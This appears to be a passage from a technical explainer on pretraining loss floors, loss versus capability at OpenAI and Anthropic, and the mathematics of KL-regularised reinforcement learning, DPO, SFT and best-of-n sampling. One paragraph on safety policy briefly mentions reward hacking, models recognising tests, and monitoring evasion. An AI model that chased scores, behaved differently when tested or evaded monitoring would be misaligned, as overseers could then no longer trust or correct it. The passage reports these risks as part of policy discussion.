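Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensembling removes a larger share of the reducible loss as the models get larger. This holds in all their model families if the floor is above about 0.2 nats per byte, and their whole range of estimates for the floor is above that. The size of the share is much less certain. For ensembles of Qwen models with a trillion parameters each, they project 33%, with a range of 17% to 42% depending on the floor.

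### Shannon's estimates from human guessing

Shannon's 1951 guessing experiments offer a comparison that does not depend on fitting a curve to model losses. He calculated that the entropy of printed English was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, given the previous 100 letters. At one byte per letter, these figures are roughly comparable with bits per byte. The Chinchilla floors below are converted to bits per byte by assuming 0.293 tokens per byte, the rate for GPT-2's tokenizer on the Pile.

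| Estimate | Text and context | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Printed English, 100 letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | MassiveText | about 0.72 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | MassiveText | about 0.77 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Educational web pages, 512 bytes | 0.59 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.46 (range 0.38 to 0.48) |

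The Chinchilla floors fall within Shannon's range, but the range is too wide to show which floor is more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached a loss of 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte, which is below Shannon's lower limit. The two results are compatible because the model had far more context than Shannon's 100 letters. Shannon also used an alphabet of only 26 letters and a space, while web pages contain punctuation and capitals, which add uncertainty, and stock phrases, which reduce it.

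### How training data changes the fitted floor

If the floor were simply the entropy of the test text, changing the training data would not move it. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that it moves a great deal. They made 23 datasets from the same source of web pages by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They then trained more than 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula for each dataset. These are the results as they added filters one after another:

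| Filters so far | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Also removing offensive pages | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Also removing garbled text | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Also removing exact duplicates | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The floor fell, rose and fell again as the data got cleaner. Using a language model to turn all the pages into questions and answers barely changed the floor, from 1.42 to 1.43, but the model-size exponent rose from 0.38 to 0.47 and the data exponent fell from 0.32 to 0.29. A mixture of two-thirds rewritten and one-third ordinary pages gave a floor of 1.53, the highest in these comparisons.

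It makes sense for the floor to depend somewhat on the training data, because a mismatch between training and test text can leave the loss above the entropy, as in Henighan's mathematics experiments. But this mismatch can only raise the floor, so it can't explain a value of 0.05 nats per token, which would mean that an ideal model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 95%. The trade-off between floor and exponent is a more likely explanation. The four filtered datasets in the table have small data exponents and low floors, while the question-and-answer comparison has data exponents of about 0.3 and floors above 1.4. When the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly, and the measured losses barely constrain the fitted floor.

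Uncertainty about the floor matters when developers use the fits to choose data. Ardalani and colleagues found that the fitted curves for different datasets often cross, so the best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Which curve ends up lower depends heavily on the floor, the least certain constant in the fits.

### Comparing training recipes by their limits

A fitted limit can still help compare methods on the same text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how best to train when data is fixed but compute is unlimited. They used the same 200 million tokens of web text for every recipe and compared the losses that each would approach as the models grew.

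The standard recipe had no such limit. Repeating the data too often or making the model too large eventually raised the loss, because the model began to memorise its training text. Its best loss was about 3.75. Kim and colleagues then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Loss now fell steadily with model size, following

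L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. An unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, with their predictions averaged, would approach 3.34. Letting both the number of models and their size grow gave a limit of 3.17. The standard recipe would need about 5.2 times as much data to match that.

These limits include the loss from having only 200 million tokens, which no amount of compute can remove under a given recipe, so they are not estimates of the entropy of text. To estimate the floor itself, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a second curve through the results for each recipe. The estimated floors were between 1.89 and 1.96, with data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The team suggests that all the recipes may approach the same floor, the entropy of the text. In that case, a better recipe would save the same proportion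 of data at every scale but would have no advantage with unlimited data.

The comparison of recipes is much more secure than the estimate of the floor. Across three random seeds, the limits at 200 million tokens varied by at most 0.02, while the gaps between recipes were 0.09 or more. Some of the ranking doesn't depend on extrapolation. An ensemble of three models had a lower loss than 3.43, the limit a single model could approach as its size increased. An ensemble of five larger models did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the data. But the floor of about 1.9 comes from a curve fitted to four amounts of data, and some of the points on that curve are themselves limits of fitted curves.

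### What a fitted floor can support

A fitted E is useful for predicting the losses of models not much larger than those in the fit, and for comparing methods on the same text with the same tokenizer and context length. Treating it as an estimate of entropy also requires assuming that the formula holds at every scale, the network could learn the true probabilities, and the training and test text come from the same distribution.

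Forecasts often rely on assumptions about the floor. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared models that process images through a separate pretrained network with models that learn from raw pixels. They predict that the raw-pixel models will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval of 4 × 10²¹ to 10²². The forecast assumes that the data alone determines the floor. If the two designs level off at different losses, the crossing could come much later or never, and the interval does not account for that possibility.

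A model's loss on fresh text gives only an upper bound on the text's entropy. A fitted floor just below the best current loss is therefore weak evidence that progress is nearly over, since fitting a slightly different formula could put the floor much lower.

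## Does a lower pretraining loss mean a more capable model?

Over several generations of models, lower pretraining loss has correlated with greater ability. But models with nearly identical losses have differed in ability as much as models released years apart. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, while users see what the model can do after post-training, often after it has reasoned at length. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss records for their models, making it possible to compare the two directly.

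### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure of general intelligence. He describes a language model as a compressor. A program can encode a text with the model's predictions, using about log₂(1/p) bits for a token the model gives probability p, so a model with a lower loss produces a smaller file.

His evidence that better compression brings greater intelligence is the order in which abilities appeared as the loss fell:

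| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (nats per token) | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. It began getting one solution after another when it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. Better models would then find ways to lower the loss further, which would produce still better models.

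Loss on a fixed text can also rank models that are many years apart, whereas benchmarks become useless as models improve. GPT-4 came close to full marks on most of the tests that researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2. Even so, Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off his chart because their training data makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability.

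The record is less useful for prediction. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The table matches losses to abilities after the fact, so nobody can use it to predict what a model at 0.70 will do. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, also asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models improves over time. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, OpenAI changed its post-training and taught its models to reason at length, and either change could have contributed to the results in mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) nonetheless finds it fascinating how well a measure of next-token prediction still tracks people's impressions of real-world performance.

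### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models. In a fit of two joined straight lines that leaves out an unreleased internal model, the loss falls by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

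The loss would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate and in almost three years at the slower one. The faster rate can't last, because a loss that falls at a constant rate eventually passes below any floor, and at this rate it would go from 0.76 to 0.60 in about a year.

The comparison also depends on an unusually slow period. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that it then changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5, released in between, did reach a lower loss. A single line through 2022 to 2025 averages the early drop with the long pause that followed, so part of the acceleration is a return to progress after that pause.

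A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation for both the pause and the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The timing is plausible, since the commenter estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

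OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. The difference matters for forecasts because a backlog of delayed improvements runs out, while automated research could keep producing new ones. A few months of data isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

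Some of the change may come from OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the published figures may not correct for. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, or 0.045 nats. That would hide two years of progress at the slower rate, so the true decline before 2026 would be steeper than the figures show, and the acceleration smaller. But a switch in 2024 could not by itself cause a fall in 2026.

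Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation. A small test set makes each loss a less certain measure of how well a model predicts code in general, but every model was scored on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage would shift all their losses in the same direction. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of time, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

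### Why a small drop can matter

A fall of a few hundredths of a nat looks trivial, but it applies to every token. A model with an average loss of L gives a text of N tokens a probability of

P = e^(−NL)

If L falls by 0.01, the probability of a typical 1,000-token text rises by a factor of e^(1,000 × 0.01) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of each token rises by only about 1%. For example, lowering the loss from 0.80 to 0.79 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 0.449 to 0.454. The total factor is large because these small increases multiply across 1,000 tokens.

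How much this helps with a real problem depends on which tokens improve. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are decisive choices, such as which lemma to try, and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. If one wrong choice ruins the solution, the model gets all ten right about once in ten million attempts. Now suppose the whole fall of 0.01 nats in average loss comes from these ten tokens. The loss on each falls by 1 nat, which raises the probability of each correct choice from 20% to 54%. The model now gets all ten right about once in 440 attempts, and has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

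The same fall in loss could also come entirely from better predicting the names a particular programmer gives to variables, without improving the model's ability to solve the problem. The average loss is the same in both cases. This is one reason why the probability a base model gives to good answers may predict the results of post-training better than its loss does.

The share of the reducible loss that a drop removes depends on the height of the floor, which for OpenAI's test set is unknown. Consider a fall from 0.80 to 0.76:

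| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |

The same fall in loss also takes more compute when the floor is higher, because it removes a larger share of the reducible loss. In the published Chinchilla law, a hundred times as much compute roughly halves the reducible loss. At that rate, removing 20% of it takes about four times as much compute, and removing 40% takes about thirty times as much. These figures are only illustrative, because the law was fitted to different text, and better training methods can replace some of the compute.

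Pachocki expects that as the loss approaches the floor, smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Arithmetic supports part of this, since a given drop removes a larger share of the remaining error when the loss is near the floor. But the remaining error may consist mostly of rare facts and habits of style, and experiments are needed to tell whether it also reflects abilities that people care about. His forecast of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 also requires the floor to be below that range, since otherwise no model could reach it on fresh text.

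### Equal losses with unequal abilities

Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026. In the accompanying post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

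To measure ability after post-training, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. These are the losses and Anthropic's index scores for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news article on Kaplan's post:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
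|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 nats in loss and by 22 points in ability. The points have no natural unit, but the gap can be compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the highest score among all models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gap of 22 points is more than three years of progress at the slower pace, or about a year and a half at the faster one. Anthropic's scores are close to Epoch AI's own, which are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, so the gap is unlikely to come from Anthropic's version of the index.

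The main difference between these models is reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem in writing before answering. A model can't do this when its loss is being measured, because it must immediately predict the next token of somebody else's text. Pachocki makes the same point in his list of the measure's weaknesses, where he says that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or made existing ones reliable.

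Claude models show a similar pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to one company's test set.

GPT-4.5 is evidence that lower loss makes a model more capable when it is compared with GPT-4o, but a counterexample when it is compared with o3. It had a much lower loss than o3 and scored 12 points less. GPT-4o is the fairer comparison, since neither it nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, as one would expect if lower loss makes models more capable and reinforcement learning adds a separate gain. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of post-training between them.

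Improvements in loss and in ability have also sped up at different times. METR would have expected the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 to come with a jump in ability, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break in trend then. To explain this, three METR researchers suggest in a note that Techkoll describes that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores when the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on each kind of progress. The note is a preliminary hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than its research reports.

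An earlier break in the index supports this explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's scores had a similar break only in late 2025. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both breaks and that Anthropic began using it later. If so, a company can speed up its progress through either post-training or pretraining, and the two speedups can happen at different times.

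The published losses can't be used to compare OpenAI's base models with Anthropic's, because the companies measured loss on different text and may use different tokenizers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, for example, have similar index scores, but we can't tell from their losses which had the stronger base model. The shapes of the loss curves are somewhat easier to compare. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

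To make a proper comparison with OpenAI's models, Microsoft measured the loss of its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. The loss was 0.819, which Microsoft described as close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that comparisons between other companies' models might need bits per byte and new shared test sets. Even on a shared text, differences in training data would affect the loss. For example, a developer could lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, without improving it much at anything else.

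The disagreement about what loss measures affects safety policy. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan supports shared measures but doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game the measure once it became a target. They might rely more on reinforcement learning instead, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores improve as the pretrained model gets larger, falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, although larger models may simply be better at recognising tests. He would combine several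 measures: capability benchmarks after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Pachocki also wants measurements other than loss, so the two differ mainly on how much weight to give it.

### Which abilities base models already show

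The gap between a base model and its post-trained versions varies greatly by task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied this with benchmark results for about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. They asked what score a developer can expect after post-training, given the amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark and amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, which they call the capability boundary. Using this cutoff keeps a few unusual models from determining the result.

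With z as the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, a simple curve describes each boundary well:

q(z) = y₀ + R / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

The curve starts near a score of y₀, rises most steeply in the middle, and levels off at y₀ + R. At 10²⁴ operations, the fitted boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge; 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark; and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

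Zhang and colleagues then compared these boundaries with base models' scores. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. The MMLU-Pro result agrees with OpenAI's finding that human-feedback training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. A knowledge question often needs only one correct choice, so a base model that has learned the fact can answer immediately. But a long mathematical solution can fail at any step, and a base model may continue an instruction as if it were part of a document instead of following it.

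The study may overstate the size of the gap, because it compares ordinary base models with nearly the best of many post-trained ones. Some of the post-trained models may also have trained on material similar to the benchmarks. But that would help on knowledge tests too, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap is so much larger in mathematics and instruction following.

The study also suggests that a base model's test scores are a poor guide to how well it can perform after post-training. Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. This is partly because the best scores in a large group are little affected by one bad training recipe. Still, the trend is evidence that more pretraining raises the scores post-training can reach, even when the base model's score doesn't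 show it. Compute is only a rough substitute for loss, since better data and methods can lower the loss without more compute.

Some boundaries also moved more than others over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to earlier models and tested them on models released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA, the share of later models under the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, later models exceeded the old boundary more often, so the score that developers could reach with the same pretraining compute kept rising. Better post-training is a likely cause, but some of the improvement may have come from adding more mathematics to the pretraining or mid-training data.

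## How does post-training change the probabilities a base model starts with?

Post-training can greatly raise a model's scores by changing how probable each answer is. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the target probabilities. A rare behaviour can become common under this formula, but how common depends on its starting probability.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

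Take a single prompt x. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(x, y) its reward. Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base model, and β is the price of each nat of divergence in units of reward. Since r equals β ln e^(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

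J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β))]

The product π₀e^(r/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), makes it one:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only distribution that maximises J. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gets the same result by setting derivatives to zero.

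The best distribution is therefore the base model's own, with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers a and b to the same prompt:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × e^([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one if its advantage in reward, divided by β, is larger than the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare answer's in the base model. Answers with equal rewards keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model.

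### A worked example

Suppose the reward is 1 for a wanted behaviour and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the wanted behaviour by e^(1/0.2) = e⁵, or about 148. If the base model shows the behaviour 1% of the time, its odds are 1 to 99. They become 148 to 99, a probability of about 60%. A behaviour that starts at one in a billion rises by the same factor, but only to about 1.5 in ten million.

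The optimum is 60% because beyond that point the penalty for divergence grows faster than the expected reward. Moving from 1% to 60% takes 2.09 nats of divergence, which carries a penalty of 0.42 units of reward and leaves a net value of 0.18. Making the behaviour certain would take ln 100 = 4.6 nats and leave a net value of only 0.08. For the one-in-a-billion behaviour, certainty would take 20.7 nats and carry a penalty of 4.1 units, compared with a reward of 1.

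A smaller β makes divergence cheaper:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Behaviour starting at 1% | Behaviour starting at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 1.5 in ten million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | over 99.99% | 33% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | 99% |

The same β has different effects on different base models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that reaching 90% correct answers requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

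Developers often set the weight on the KL penalty far below 0.2. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 when training on GSM8K, which would multiply the odds by e^1000, a number with 435 digits. (This estimate is rough because the training methods in that paper also rescale the rewards.) At such low weights, the formula would make almost any behaviour common, however rare it was to begin with, so the KL penalty can't be the main thing that confines this kind of training to what the base model already does. A more important limit is that the model has to produce a successful answer before training can reward it.

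As β approaches zero, π* approaches the base model with the wrong answers filtered out. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.9% and another 0.1%, and everything else is wrong. In the limit, the two solutions get 90% and 10%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that no choice of β changes this 9:1 ratio, so the objective never favours an unusual correct solution over a familiar one. The paper also shows that a small β turns slight differences in reward into near-certainty. At β = 0.001, if one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the score comes from a learned reward model, a difference that small may be noise.

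### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each answer. The worked example is the same calculation as for a medical test. If 1% of people have a disease, and a positive result is 148 times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't, a person who tests positive has a 60% chance of having it.

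The evidence here is hypothetical, since nobody has observed anything new about the world. Training moves the model toward what the base model would have written, given that its answer met a certain standard. The reward defines that standard, so a badly chosen reward makes it a bad one.

This reading explains what the KL penalty is for. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, so if one answer is best, the model should always give it. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and a perfect search for good answers. With the penalty, training approximates a posterior distribution that keeps much of the base model's variety. Under this reading, training can go wrong because the reward defines the wrong target or because the model ends up far from the right one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge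 that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why expected reward during training on human feedback grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO applies the same formula in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Any model can therefore be treated as the optimum for some reward, which one can read off from how far the model has moved from its starting point. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference in their rewards:

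P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(a) − r(b)])

Both rewards contain the same term, β ln Z(x), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The resulting prediction of human choices uses only the probabilities of the two answers under the two models. DPO adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, without sampling from the model during training.

For example, suppose people prefer a to b 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.2, the target multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by e^(ln 4/0.2) = 4⁵ = 1,024. If the starting model was 100 times as likely to write b as a, the trained model should be about ten times as likely to write a as b.

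DPO usually starts from the SFT model, so it reweights that model's probabilities, and its target distribution may be far from the base model's. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a new target

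SFT fits the model π to a distribution of demonstrations, q(y|x). Like pretraining loss, its expected loss is the sum of an entropy, here that of the demonstrations, and a divergence, KL(q‖π). The base model matters only because training starts from its weights, since it doesn't appear in this objective.

That makes a large difference for rare behaviours. If every demonstration shows the one-in-a-billion behaviour, the target probability is 100%, and the model doesn't have to find the behaviour by chance. Li and Liu put SFT and reinforcement learning on the same scale by working out the reward for which the demonstrations would be optimal. This reward is β ln [q(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. With β = 0.2, it is 4.1 for a behaviour that is certain in the demonstrations and has a probability of one in a billion in the base model, compared with the reward of 1 in the worked example. The equivalence is only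 mathematical, since SFT computes no such reward. SFT also uses a limited number of demonstrations, and where they give no guidance, the model's answers still come largely from its earlier training.

SFT can also aim at the same target as reinforcement learning. Fan proves that SFT on answers sampled from the starting model, each weighted by e^(r/β) in the loss, has π* as its best fit. In the worked example, each success would count 148 times as much as each failure. Discarding the failures would change the target success rate from 60% to 100%. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) therefore warns that keeping only high-scoring answers is not enough to reproduce the result of reinforcement learning, because the sampling and the weights together determine the target.

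Training only on successes has a simple effect on each step of an answer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows with Bayes' rule that the new probability of a step is its old probability multiplied by

(chance of success after taking the step) / (chance of success before choosing it)

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time overall, but 5% of the time when it starts by drawing a diagram, it becomes five times as likely to start that way.

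In experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, Fan found that methods with equally fine-grained feedback produced nearly identical updates when the starting model covered the good answers well, but diverged when coverage was poor. So whether SFT and reinforcement learning differ in practice may depend less on the loss than on whether good answers appear among the samples.

### Best-of-n sampling

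Best-of-n sampling reaches similar distributions without further training. A program draws n answers from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the checker is accurate, the chance of returning a correct answer is pass@n.

For a behaviour that starts at 1%, best-of-n with 91 samples gives a success rate of 60%, the same as training with β = 0.2. If the program breaks ties at random, the two methods produce identical distributions. For very rare behaviours, best-of-n multiplies the probability by about n, so training at β = 0.2 has about the same effect as drawing 148 samples per prompt. The main practical difference is that best-of-n repeats the search for every question, while training does it once.

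The distribution that best-of-n produces is never very far from the base model:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

This bound is 3.5 nats for 91 samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Many papers had treated it as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. In the example with 91 samples, the true divergence is 2.09 nats. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model rarely produces the same answer twice, and loose when a few answers have most of the probability. Beirami and colleagues also prove that an answer chosen from n samples beats a single sample from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

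With more than two levels of reward, best-of-n and π* generally differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that picks among the n samples at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with reward. This version's divergence from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but this guarantee is of little use when β is small.

### Can researchers measure the line between elicitation and creation?

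Li and Liu restate the formula in the language of physics. They call the negative of the reward an energy, and training then minimises

F = expected energy + β × KL(π‖π₀)

This has the form of free energy, with β in the role of temperature. The new name doesn't change the mathematics, but they use it to argue about capability. Their criterion is whether training only reweights behaviour within the base model's accessible support (what it can produce within a finite budget), which is elicitation, or extends that support, which is creation. They distinguish four cases:

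| The behaviour in the base model | What it takes to make it reliable |
|---|---|
| Common in ordinary samples | Demonstrations or preferences that stabilise it |
| Rare, but present in a large set of samples | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
| Reachable only through a series of unlikely steps | Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or feedback from an environment |
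| Absent for practical purposes | New information, or a different base model |

The first two rows are elicitation. The third is a borderline case, where post-training can create a capability if it changes how the model generates its attempts. The second row is easy to mistake for creation because scores can jump when a rare behaviour becomes common. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on checker-selected successes, since ordinary demonstrations may not contain those successes.

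Nobody can measure accessible support directly, and Li and Liu acknowledge that it has no unique estimator. It depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature, the checker and the budget.

Failing to find a behaviour in a base model's samples is also weak evidence that the model couldn't produce it. If none of 1,000 samples succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound. Reweighting with β = 0.2 would raise 0.3% to 31%, and a small enough β would raise it to nearly 100%. Post-training could therefore take a model from no successes in 1,000 attempts to reliable success through elicitation alone.

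The chance that a base model solves a problem is the total probability it gives to all correct solutions, which again has to be estimated by sampling. The probability it gives to a single solution from the trained model can be far lower. A particular text of 1,000 tokens at an average of 0.8 nats per token has a probability of e^−800, even if the base model often writes an equivalent solution in other words.

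The criterion is least clear about search. Li and Liu include search in the budget that defines what a base model can reach, but they also list it among the ways a model can go beyond that reach. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. If it attempts the whole solution each time, it succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. With a program that checks each step and retries until it is right, the model needs only about 1,000 attempts at single steps. Whether a model that learns to solve such problems has gained a new capability therefore depends on whether the base model was allowed to use the same program.

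Researchers can still test whether post-training elicits an ability or creates it if they fix the base model, prompts, checker, search method and number of samples before comparing models. The result would apply only to those conditions. The base model's success would be much stronger evidence that post-training elicited the ability than its failure would be that post-training created it.

### Where real training departs from the formula

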